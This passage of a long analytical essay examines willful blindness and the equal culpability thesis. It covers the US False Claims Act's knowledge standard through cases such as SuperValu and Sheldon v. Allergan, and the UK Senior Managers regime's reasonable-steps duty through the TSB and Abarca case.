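The case for convicting this executive of a crime that requires knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The executive doesn't actually know about the fraud, so a court that convicts him is accepting some other state of mind in place of knowledge.
2. Punishment should match blame.
3. People who are willfully blind to a fact are as much to blame as people who know it.
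4. It is therefore just to accept willful blindness in place of knowledge.

The third premise, which legal theorists call the equal culpability thesis, is the most disputed, but the rest of the argument has problems too.

The *Model Penal Code* tries to avoid substituting deliberate ignorance for knowledge by defining awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Robbins rejected this solution in *The Ostrich Instruction* (1990). A reckless person is also aware of a risk, so the Code's definition makes the difference between knowledge and recklessness a matter of degree. Robbins thought deliberate ignorance was a kind of recklessness.

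The definition also fits willful blindness badly. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), imagine a stranger who pays two tourists $100 each to carry home a suitcase and assures them that one of the two cases is empty. Each tourist thinks there is at most an even chance that their case contains drugs. That isn't a high probability, but a tourist who takes the money and doesn't look still seems willfully ignorant. Conversely, Sarch points out that someone who thinks drugs are 60% likely and has no feasible way to check might count as knowing under the Code without having avoided finding out.

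Husak and Callender accept that many willfully blind people do know, because the evidence that makes them afraid to look is often strong enough to amount to knowledge. B, who heard that the valve had almost certainly leaked, may be one of them. But Husak and Callender argue that this can't be true of everyone who is willfully blind. Suppose Smith and Jones each believe, on the same thin evidence, that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to test it. Jones has a ruby, which a diamond would scratch, but he doesn't use it because he doesn't want to find out. Jones has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith doesn't know, neither does Jones.

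The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises as easily as it seems to. Long before Justice Kennedy objected to punishment by analogy in the fryer case, Husak and Callender made the same point using the example of an assassin who misses. The assassin may be as much to blame as one who kills, but a court can't convict him of murder because murder requires a death.

Sarch replies that legislatures can write into the statute that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. That would deal with most of the problem for a new law on attestations, because its drafters can say in advance that avoiding the facts is an offence. Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, asks why the law should then pretend that the person knew. If reckless conduct is already a crime, a legislature could raise the sentence for the worst cases. If it isn't, people may not realise that "knowing"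 in the statute covers them. Agule seems right, since an offence called "deliberately avoiding the facts before signing" would give officers clearer warning than a special legal meaning of "knowing".

### Two executives and an unopened report

Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce defended the third premise by observing that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that a plan was illegal. Husak and Callender answer that this shows only that the willfully blind are dishonest, and that some dishonest people are worse than others.

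It also matters whom we compare the willfully ignorant with. Sarch compares a willfully ignorant person with someone who knows but is otherwise identical. We could instead compare them with the least blameworthy person who could be guilty of the same crime, such as a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud she knows about. She is guilty but not very blameworthy, and a slightly careless accountant could easily be as blameworthy as she is. Courts that used this comparison could treat slight carelessness as knowledge of fraud.

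Two executives, Hill and Reyes, run similar chemical plants. Each has an engineer's report on a valve, strongly suspects that it describes a leak, and leaves it unopened. Hill is afraid that if she read it, she would have to stop production and lose a large contract. Reyes wants to read his, but the company's lawyers have advised him not to, so that he can never be accused of knowing about a leak. Both valves have leaked, and both executives sign a statement that their plant has released no banned chemical. Are they as blameworthy as an executive who reads the report and signs anyway?

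Husak and Callender would look at motive. On their definition, willfully ignorant people have good reason to be suspicious, fail to use a quick and reliable way of checking, and stay ignorant so that they will have a defence if caught. Reyes fits this definition, but Hill fits it only if she was also thinking about a defence. It's hard to see, though, why protecting a contract is a better reason for leaving the report unopened than avoiding prosecution.

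They also suspected that many willfully ignorant people deserve less blame because they play minor parts, as couriers do. They could barely imagine the organiser of a drug operation staying ignorant. Ignorance at the top is much easier to imagine in a large company, where the chief executive is furthest from the laboratory and has the most control over what it reports.

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban 1999) discusses defence lawyers, who rarely ask clients whether they committed the crime and quickly interrupt a client who seems too eager to confess. Luban argues that blame depends largely on what the ignorant person would have done had they known the truth. Someone who would have gone ahead anyway is using ignorance only as a shield and is as blameworthy as someone who knows, while someone who would have stopped is less blameworthy.

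This test favours Hill, who avoided the report because it would have made her stop. She seems a little better than an executive who reads about the leak and carries on. But she kept her conscience from affecting what she did, so it didn't help the people downstream. The test would also be hard to use in court. We don't know what Reyes would have done, and he may not know either, but almost any executive could claim afterwards that they would have shut the plant.

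Deborah Hellman, in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), argues that contrived ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. She thinks lawyers and doctors can be justified in deliberately staying ignorant of whether a client or patient is telling the truth. A defence lawyer, for example, has to represent guilty clients as well as innocent ones.

Hill has no comparable justification. Reyes's case depends on why the lawyers gave their advice. If they had wanted an outside investigator to see the report first, so that nobody at the plant could interfere with the inquiry, he would have had a good reason to leave it closed and an equally good reason not to sign until the investigator had finished. But the lawyers only wanted to protect him from an accusation, so their advice explains his conduct without justifying it. It may still reduce his blame somewhat,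 because people reasonably defer to lawyers on legal questions.

### A duty to find out

In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch rejected the versions of the equal culpability thesis offered by Husak, Luban and Hellman, and proposed a duty of reasonable investigation instead. People who realise that what they plan to do may harm interests the law protects have a duty to look into the risk. A willfully ignorant person therefore commits two wrongs, failing to investigate and then going ahead recklessly. Each shows too little regard for the same people, and together they can be as bad as acting with knowledge, particularly if the check would have been easy and the person had no legally recognised reason to skip it. *Knowledge by Any Other Name* explains that the duty applies only if the person knows that they can investigate without undue harm.

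On this account Hill and Reyes are both about as blameworthy as an executive who knew, because each only had to open a document. Their motives don't affect their guilt, although Sarch allows that a judge may consider them in sentencing. This account fits attestations most naturally of the four, because signing a statement gives an officer a much clearer duty to check than a courier has.

Agule doubts that adding up two wrongs is enough to justify treating willful blindness as knowledge. He imagines a driver who suspects that a car contains drugs but has no way to find them. The driver travels more than 100 kilometres to the border, thinks about the risk several times, and keeps going. Like a willfully blind person, he missed several chances to stop, and he may show as much disregard as someone who briefly acted with knowledge. But it seems wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge,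 since he never avoided finding anything out. Agule suspects that willful blindness needs a closer connection to knowledge than the number of missed chances provides.

In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), Sarch would go further than existing law in one respect. He argues that people who repeatedly and recklessly let themselves stay ignorant can also deserve to be treated as if they knew. He has in mind lawyers, accountants and other professionals whose clients commit fraud. This principle might cover C, who didn't telephone the laboratory, if C ignored a similar warning every year. If C consciously decided not to call, even once, C already meets Sarch's basic definition of willful ignorance, which covers deliberately failing to take a reasonably available step.

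Yaffe (2018) argues more directly for equal blame. On his view, knowledge matters because knowingly doing harm reveals how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. He uses a simple formal model to show that failing to inquire can reveal the same thing.

Suppose that running the plant is worth 10 to an officer, a leak would do 100 of harm to other people, and the officer thinks a leak is 80% likely. The officer counts harm to others at some fraction *w* of its full size. An officer who knew about the leak would keep running the plant only if 100*w* were less than 10, so *w* would have to be below 0.1.

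If the officer doesn't know whether there is a leak but can ask for free, running the plant without asking is worth 10 − 80*w* on average. Asking, and running the plant only if there is no leak, is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2. The officer prefers not to ask only if 10 − 80*w* is greater than 2, which again requires *w* to be below 0.1. So anyone who would stop on learning of a leak would also ask, and an officer who prefers not to ask cares as little about others as one who knows of the leak and runs the plant anyway.

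The match is exact only when asking leaves the officer no worse off. If asking leaves the officer worse off by 1, someone with a *w* of 0.11 won't ask but would stop if told. The example also assumes that people weigh things the same way before and after they learn the truth. Hill doesn't, and she avoids reading the report because she would stop if she read it. Whether equal blame holds for real people therefore depends partly on how many are like Hill.

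### What people do when they can avoid finding out

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, offered participants a choice between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants still knew their own payments, but there was a 50% chance that the stranger's two payments were swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the payments had not been swapped, only 38% chose the equal split.

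Only a few dozen people made these choices, but many researchers have since run similar experiments. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information that they could easily have obtained. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

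Some of those who stay ignorant would presumably have been selfish anyway. Participants who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than those who were told automatically, according to Medical Xpress (2023), which suggests that more generous people tend to ask. But this can't explain why generosity fell overall. If those who asked behaved as they would have if told automatically, the whole 15.6-point fall came from the 40% who didn't ask. This suggests that about four in ten of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been generous if told. The estimate is rough because the pooled experiments differed in many ways.

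So people like Hill seem to be common, even when asking is free. If Luban is right about what matters, this is a problem for the equal culpability thesis, because many people who avoid information would not have done harm knowingly. It also means that showing them the facts would often have prevented the harm, which is a good reason to make signers look, whatever one thinks about blame.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many officers would sign blindly. The participants played for small sums, had no duty to find out, and didn't vouch for anything to an authority. Most of them avoided information by not pressing a button, which is closer to C's silence than to B's instruction. In the original experiment, the chance of harming the stranger was only one in two, while a foreman's warning might make a leak almost certain. An officer who might go to prison for knowing has a much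 stronger reason to stay ignorant than these participants did, but also has more to lose if a colleague testifies about it.

Vu and colleagues found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. If officers do the same, a stern moral warning at the top of an attestation could backfire. Vu has suggested that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and may encourage them to look away, though she says this still needs testing. She recommends making the ethical option the default. At the chemical plant, this could mean that the laboratory automatically sends every result to the signing officer. C would then receive the result without having to call, and B would have to tell the laboratory to break its routine.

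## Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard under the False Claims Act

C, who heard the foreman's warning and never called the laboratory, might escape a US criminal conviction because C did nothing active to stay ignorant. The False Claims Act, a civil law, covers people like C much more clearly. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or knowingly supports one with a false statement, normally owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private individuals, often current or former employees, can sue on the government's behalf and generally keep 15% to 30% of what they recover.

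### What "knowingly" covers

Under the False Claims Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they have actual knowledge that information is false, or if they act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

Congress added this definition in 1986. The Act dates from 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union Army. By the 1980s, some courts applied it only to people who actually knew a claim was false, or even specifically intended to submit a false one. In *The False Claims Reform Act of 1985* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee complained that the government could not reach corporate officers who "insulate themselves from knowledge of false claims submitted by lower-level subordinates", and called this conduct "ostrich-like".

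The committee's bill was stricter than the final law. It required people who claimed public money to make a "reasonable and prudent" inquiry, and made them liable for gross negligence of that duty. Congress replaced this standard with deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A statement in the House hearing record (Subcommittee on Administrative Law and Governmental Relations, 1986) described the target as people who certify information without personal knowledge of it or "reasonable investigative efforts". Both the House statement and the Senate report excluded honest mistakes and mere negligence. Congress plainly wanted signers to make some inquiry, but it didn't specify how much.

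### What SuperValu believed about its prices

Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, often pay a pharmacy no more for a drug than its "usual and customary" price to the public. Mondaq's *SuperValu Wins False Claims Act Case* explains that SuperValu, which ran pharmacies inside its grocery stores, began in 2006 to match any lower competitor's price that a customer could show. If a drug's list price was $30 and SuperValu sold it for $4 to customers who asked for a match, SuperValu would report $30 to the government as its usual and customary price.

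Two whistleblowers, Tracy Schutte and Michael Yarberry, sued SuperValu. The trial court ruled that the reported prices were false, because SuperValu had offered price matching to every cash customer. But it also ruled that SuperValu could not have acted knowingly, because the phrase "usual and customary" was ambiguous and SuperValu's prices fitted an "objectively reasonable" reading of it. The Seventh Circuit agreed. On this view, SuperValu would win even if its executives had thought all along that their claims were false.

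The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). The test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, so a reading its lawyers think of later cannot help. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Thomas's comment that SuperValu might have made "a forgivable mistake" if it had honestly thought the phrase meant retail prices. The Seventh Circuit had asked only whether other people might have made that mistake.

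SuperValu also argued that a false statement about the law is not fraud. The Court replied that SuperValu had made a statement about facts, because it told the government what its usual and customary prices were, not what "usual and customary" meant.

The Court defined each of the three states of mind. If the plant officer's statement about banned chemicals supported a claim for a federal grant, the definitions would apply to the five signers as follows.

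| State of mind | The Court's definition | Signers it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | Being aware that the claim is false | A |
| Deliberate ignorance | Being aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false, and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm whether it is | B and C |
| Reckless disregard | Being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false, and submitting it anyway | B and C |

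The Act therefore clearly covers C, but willful blindness may not. The Act's "deliberate ignorance" is easier to prove than willful blindness as the Court defined it in the fryer case, because a substantial risk is enough and deciding not to make a telephone call can count as avoiding a step to check the truth. Even if C meant to call and forgot, C still signed while conscious of the risk. The Act would also cover B and C if the foreman had said only that the valve might well have leaked, although that moderate risk is probably too low for willful blindness.

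D never thought about the valve, so none of the three definitions covers D. But in a footnote that ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* quotes, the Court noted that in some areas of civil law, a person can be reckless for ignoring a risk "so obvious that it should have been known", even without being conscious of it. The Court did not decide whether this applies to the Act, so D might still be found reckless.

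George Krizek, a psychiatrist in Washington, let other people prepare his bills and did not review them. The bills for some days added up to more than 24 hours of work. In 1997 the federal appeals court there agreed that he had been reckless, and described reckless disregard as an aggravated form of gross negligence. By that standard D would be liable if the stock figures were as absurd as Krizek's bills, but it's unclear whether the decision still holds given the Supreme Court's emphasis on what the defendant believed.

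### A jury finds knowledge but no loss

SuperValu went to trial in February 2025. Judge Myerscough (2025), in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu, Inc.*, described the evidence about the company's state of mind. Executives testified that they had believed price matching did not affect their usual and customary price. But in emails they had called the approach "stealthy" and acknowledged that routine matching would "affect the integrity" of the price they reported. The companies that handled drug claims had also reminded SuperValu that the price had to include matched discounts.

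On 5 March the jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but had not caused the government any loss. SuperValu had argued that overcharging for a patient in Medicare's drug programme would not necessarily cost the government money, according to Mondaq's *No Cause for Concern*. Because Myerscough had instructed the jury that the whistleblowers must prove a loss, SuperValu won and owed nothing, not even the penalty for each claim. She refused to order a new trial in October 2025.

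Some other appeals courts allow the penalty without any loss, and the Senate Judiciary Committee read the Act the same way in 1986. Myerscough noted that the Seventh Circuit had not decided the question. The question matters a great deal for attestations meant to inform an authority, because a false statement about a chemical release may not cost the authority anything.

### When a company knows the government disagrees

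In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit applied the SuperValu ruling to a drug manufacturer, Forest Laboratories. Manufacturers must report their "best price" for each drug so that Medicaid benefits from the lowest private-market price. Troy Sheldon, a former Forest manager, alleged that the company often paid discounts to two customers on the same drug but reported only the larger one. If a care facility got 15% off and the patient's insurer got 18%, Forest received 67% of the full price but reported 82%. Sheldon put the total underpayment to Medicaid at $686.64 million.

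When the Medicaid agency proposed a new regulation in 2006, Forest wrote to the agency that the wording seemed to require manufacturers to add such discounts together, and urged it to change the wording. The agency did not. Forest then audited its discounts and stopped paying double discounts to most customers. Sheldon alleged that Forest deliberately left some of its biggest customers out of the audit, kept paying them double discounts, and went on reporting only the larger of the two.

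In *United States ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales, LLC*, Judge Berner (2026) held that these allegations, if true, could show reckless disregard. A company that learns that the government reads a rule differently but keeps using its own reading may be aware of a substantial risk that its claims are false. The decision only lets the suit continue. Berner left the trial court to determine whether Forest's prices were false, and explained that ambiguity is no defence on that question because a reasonable reading can still be wrong.

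The dissenting judge, Barbara Keenan, would have ended the case there because she thought "the lowest price available" plainly means a price that some actual buyer could pay, and nobody could buy the drug at 67%. If she is right, Forest's reports were true, and its worries about the agency's view are irrelevant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales, LLC* (2026) similarly argued that a company cannot have the guilty state of mind if it adopts the best reading of the law. The Fourth Circuit refused to rehear the case in April.

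Forest's letter became evidence against it, which might discourage companies from asking regulators difficult questions. But a company that suspects a problem and deliberately doesn't ask risks a finding of deliberate ignorance. Sheldon's account of the audit is more damaging than the letter because it suggests that Forest knew where the problem was and chose not to look there.

A suit like Sheldon's is also easier to start than an investors' suit for securities fraud, because a whistleblower under the Act can allege knowledge in general terms. Berner observed that since 2023 judges have overwhelmingly refused to dismiss such suits for weak allegations about knowledge. But Sidley reports that a Pennsylvania court dismissed a suit against Philips Respironics in February 2026 because the whistleblower's allegations about knowledge were vague.

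### Certifications "to the best of my knowledge"

Many claims for federal money come with a qualified certification. A hospital's chief financial officer or administrator certifies that its annual Medicare cost report is true, correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The eCFR's *Required certifications* prescribes nearly the same words for financial reports on federal grants. Another rule in the eCFR requires data from Medicaid insurers to be certified based on "best information, knowledge, and belief". A deputy may sign that certification, but the chief executive or chief financial officer remains "ultimately responsible".

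The qualifier protects signers less here than it did in the AmTrust case. The claim for money can be false regardless of the certification's wording, because a hospital that bills for costs it never incurred isn't entitled to the money even if its finance chief believed the report. The government then has to prove only reckless disregard. The cost report form also includes an unqualified statement that the signer has examined the report. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit quoted the Senate's remarks about ostriches when it upheld liability for a California psychiatric hospital's false cost reports.

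The same court's 2016 decision in *Swoben v. United Healthcare* dealt with the wording of a qualified certification. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme receive more money for sicker patients, and certify their patients' diagnoses on their "best knowledge, information, and belief". James Swoben alleged that several insurers had reviewed medical records to find diagnoses they had forgotten to claim, but had designed the reviews not to reveal claimed diagnoses that the records didn't support, so that the reviews could only raise their income. The Ninth Circuit held that an insurer that deliberately designs its reviews to miss such errors cannot truthfully give the certification.

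This reasoning could cover the plant officer who arranged in 2020 for all laboratory results to go no further than a deputy, even though the willful blindness test probably doesn't. Someone who has deliberately blocked the main source of information about leaks can hardly claim to be giving their best knowledge. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Swoben could revise his complaint, not whether the insurers had deliberately blocked information in this way.

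Cigna, another insurer, argued that the requirements behind its data certifications were ambiguous. Four days after the SuperValu ruling, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Tennessee cited it in an *Intervenors Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) to show that ambiguity alone does not rule out knowledge. Cigna paid $172 million that September to settle this and related allegations, and agreed to have its top executives and directors sign annual certifications about compliance.

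Defence contractors must make a stricter attestation. Under rules that began to take effect in December 2024, a senior official must affirm each year, without a knowledge qualifier, that the company has implemented the required cybersecurity measures and will maintain them. Even before these rules, contractors had to report a security score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025. The company may have believed the first score when it reported it, but after the consultant's report it could no longer claim not to know that the score was wrong.

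Universities and hospitals that apply for medical research grants rely on a kind of sub-certification. The researcher assures the institution that the application is accurate to the best of the researcher's knowledge, and an official then certifies it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a similar qualifier. In 2019 the Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese government grants to two of its researchers. The Justice Department also alleged that the institute had answered NIH's questions about those grants with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over a researcher's undisclosed funding.

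Settlements don't establish what anyone knew. Most are with companies, but in 2026 the psychiatric hospital operator Oglethorpe, its founder and two senior executives agreed to pay a combined $32 million. The Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M* alleges that they kept Medicare overpayments Oglethorpe's own consultants had identified. In August The Villages Health System, a Florida medical group, agreed to pay $541.5 million over false diagnosis codes that it had disclosed itself, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Villages Health System LLC Agrees to $541.5M Settlement* (2026).

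### Does the Act punish honest disagreement?

Businesses object that the Act lets the government turn a dispute over a vague rule into a fraud accusation. A company that faces triple damages may settle even if its reading of the rule is right. ArentFox Schiff notes that the Supreme Court gave little guidance to a company that thinks its conduct has about an even chance of being legal.

This objection is now being tested by a certification about diversity programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to require contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions, which establishes in advance one of the things the government must prove under the Act. In May the Justice Department launched an initiative to bring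 False Claims Act cases over such programmes. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the administration as using the Act to pursue its "policy and political goals".

Federal anti-discrimination law already bound most of these organisations, but people disagree about which diversity programmes it forbids. In spring 2025, a federal judge in Chicago, Matthew Kennelly, temporarily stopped the Labor Department from requiring the certification from Chicago Women in Trades, a training charity. He pointed out that the government had declined to explain what makes a programme illegal.

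The usual reply is that the Act protects honest mistakes. A university that sincerely believes its mentoring scheme is lawful, and is unaware of any serious risk that it's wrong, does not act knowingly even if a court later disagrees. Excusing every reasonable reading would protect dishonest signers too. *Reasonable, But Wrong*, a Columbia Law Review article published before the SuperValu ruling, warned that defendants could then exploit any ambiguity they found, even if they had intended to defraud the government.

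This reply is convincing about SuperValu, whose own emails suggested that it doubted its prices, but weaker about the diversity certification. In July 2025 the Justice Department published guidance listing many practices it considers unlawful or risky, so few universities can now say they don't know the government's view. On the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, that knowledge could help show reckless disregard. The government would still have to prove that a university's diversity program is illegal, and the guidance doesn't settle that. Careful legal advice should also help show that the university was not taking an unjustifiable risk. But a university has to sign the certification before any court has ruled, and may drop a lawful program to avoid years of litigation.

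The objection is much weaker when the certification is about a plain fact. If the rules list the banned chemicals, whether a plant released one doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the law. A promise to comply with "all applicable law" requires the signer to predict how courts will resolve disputes, and it gives whoever controls enforcement considerable power over signers.

### Whether private people can keep suing

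Private suits accounted for $5.34 billion of the $6.88 billion that the government recovered under the Act in fiscal year 2025, according to Phelps Dunbar. Whistleblowers received $330 million. Defendants now argue that these suits are unconstitutional because they let private people exercise power that belongs to the president and to officials appointed under the Constitution.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument based on the Constitution's rules for appointing officers. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously overturned her decision on 1 September 2026 and sent the case back for her to consider two other arguments about presidential power, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026) reports. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* noted that similar challenges were pending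 in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Third Circuit had heard one in March in an appeal against a $1.64 billion award. Three Supreme Court justices have encouraged such challenges, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, so the Court may well take up the question.

If private suits ended, the Act's definition of "knowingly" would stay the same, but the government would find knowledge harder to prove. Evidence that a signer was conscious of a risk usually comes from someone inside the company, as it did at Forest. In C's case, that person is the foreman, who currently has a financial reason to come forward.

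## The duty to take reasonable steps: senior managers in British finance

D, who never noticed that the stock figures made no sense, may escape liability under the False Claims Act because D was not conscious of any risk. British financial regulators could penalize D more easily. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, they ask what a competent person in the same post would have done, and they can fine a manager who did less, even one who suspected nothing.

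The regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021. Parliament created it on the advice of a commission that studied the failures behind the 2008 financial crisis. The commission said in 2013 that senior bankers knew nobody would punish them for what they couldn't see, and had "promptly donned the blindfolds".

### Named managers and what they owe

A firm must give each important area of its business to a named senior manager and record who is responsible for what. It must also assign certain responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explains that one of these is making sure the firm follows the rules on outsourcing. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers. A second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

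The word "certification" in the regime's name refers to a yearly check in which firms certify that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The term has little to do with attestations.

Regulators can hold a senior manager responsible for a failure in two main ways. Under the statutory duty of responsibility, they must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity where the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 separately requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Regulators don't have to prove knowledge or intent under either, but neither imposes strict liability, because a manager who took reasonable steps is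 not liable even if the firm broke the rules.

The FCA compares the manager's steps with those a competent person would have taken in the same role, at the same time and in the same circumstances. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, and whether they drew sensible conclusions from it. It also looks at whether the manager delegated work to suitable people and supervised them, and whether reporting lines worked. The FCA's guidance says that managers who accept "implausible or unsatisfactory explanations" from subordinates without testing them fail to inform themselves properly, so a manager can't simply collect signed assurances.

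### Who has to prove it

A law passed in 2013 originally put the burden of proof on the manager. Once a regulator had shown a breach in a manager's area, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Critics called this a presumption of guilt. In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop the presumption and extend the regime to the rest of the financial industry, and Parliament removed the presumption in 2016. The regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, described the change as one of process, not substance.

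The burden of proof could still change the result of a case. Suppose that E made proper inquiries, but neither D nor E kept notes and nobody at the plant remembers what either of them did. Both would lose if the burden were on the officer, and both would probably win if it were on the regulator. The original rule would have been unfair to E, but it would have given every manager a strong reason to write down what they checked before signing. They still have some reason to, because a regulator that investigates will ask for those records.

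### The letter behind TSB's attestation

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new British version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to build and run it.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had previously run. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, TSB had little visibility of the companies doing the work. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers that had no contract with TSB for this work. Eleven of them provided critical or important functions, and SABIS considered four of those critical.

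TSB had warnings well before the migration. In October 2017 a report to the board raised the concern that TSB still didn't understand the risks in SABIS's services, including those from its suppliers. A second report that month, which Abarca helped write, covered the few services that TSB had already moved. Some had failed because of defects that testing hadn't caught, and recovery had been too slow. To his credit, Abarca had just played a key part in postponing the main migration, which TSB had planned for November. The new date was a weekend in April 2018.

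| Date in April 2018 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 April | SABIS asks its critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca. Three of the four suppliers have confirmed, and some tests are unfinished |
| 10 April | The last supplier confirms. TSB's board meets the same day to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 12 April | TSB gives Lloyds notice and loses that right |
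| 17 April | SABIS completes the outstanding tests, and Abarca signs his attestation |
| 18 April | The board receives a 972-page memorandum that recommends going ahead and includes the attestation |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates |

In its letter of 5 April, SABIS said it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. It reported that three suppliers were "confident that their infrastructure is fit for purpose", and it expected no trouble getting the fourth confirmation. The PRA later found that SABIS's letter and the suppliers' confirmations were, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" and not statements of readiness. All but one also carried caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the suppliers' confirmations to TSB at the time, and Abarca never checked whether SABIS had assessed them critically.

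The heads of TSB's business functions signed identical attestations, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. In it, he stated that SABIS "is prepared" for the migration. He added that SABIS had confirmed that it "will have performed" whatever its contract required by then, and would be ready to perform the rest. He wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

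The paragraph did not mention any unfinished tests or caveats. SABIS's letter was in an online data room with the other evidence, but Abarca did not attach it and it was not in the board's papers. The directors relied on his word instead. By then a supplier's hopeful forecast had become a senior executive's statement of present fact, which could have happened without anyone in the chain lying.

The data moved successfully, but the new platform began to fail almost immediately. The failures disrupted online, mobile and telephone banking and affected all 550 branches. The disruption reached 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million.

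### What the PRA held against Abarca

In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca for breaching Conduct Rule 2. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his income in the last tax year before the migration, and took off 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, less than six weeks' pay.

The PRA found that Abarca should have ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the problems with the earlier services. He should also have obtained better evidence that SABIS and its critical suppliers had finished their preparations, and that SABIS was supervising those suppliers properly. He was "over-reliant" on the letter of 5 April. He knew that tests had been outstanding when SABIS wrote it, but he never asked for an updated letter. This last failing is the hardest to excuse, because the request would have taken one email and SABIS finished the tests on the day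 he signed.

Abarca's breach was poor supervision of a supplier, and the attestation was part of the evidence for it. The PRA did not find that he was dishonest or reckless, or accuse him of making a false statement. A law like Section 906, which requires knowledge, would not have covered him. The False Claims Act's test of reckless disregard probably wouldn't have either, unless someone could show that he was conscious of a serious risk that SABIS wasn't ready. Of the five signers, he is closest to D, although unlike D he did ask a question.

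Asking SABIS for more might not have prevented the failure. The direct causes were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption, but it did not show that a firmer letter would have revealed these faults. SABIS felt comfortable before its tests were complete, so it might well have signed an unqualified confirmation on 17 April. A formal reassessment of SABIS seems more likely to have helped, because TSB staff would have had to examine SABIS's work themselves. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

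### Hunter and Staley

The PRA has also applied the reasonable steps standard to a chief executive's control of lending. In 2025 it fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, and banned him from senior roles in finance. Banks may lend only a limited amount to any one group of connected borrowers, and Wyelands had broken these limits through lending linked to the businesses of its owner, the steel magnate Sanjeev Gupta. No supplier's letter hid the problem, and a chief executive was presumably in a good position to ask about connections that led back to the bank's own owner.

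The case of Jes Staley, former chief executive of Barclays, concerned an untrue statement to a regulator. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Barclays replied in a letter that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. In fact Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his most cherished friends, and had been in touch with him in the days before Barclays announced the appointment. Staley hadn't drafted the letter, and the bank's chairman signed it, but Staley had approved it and knew the facts better than anyone else at Barclays.

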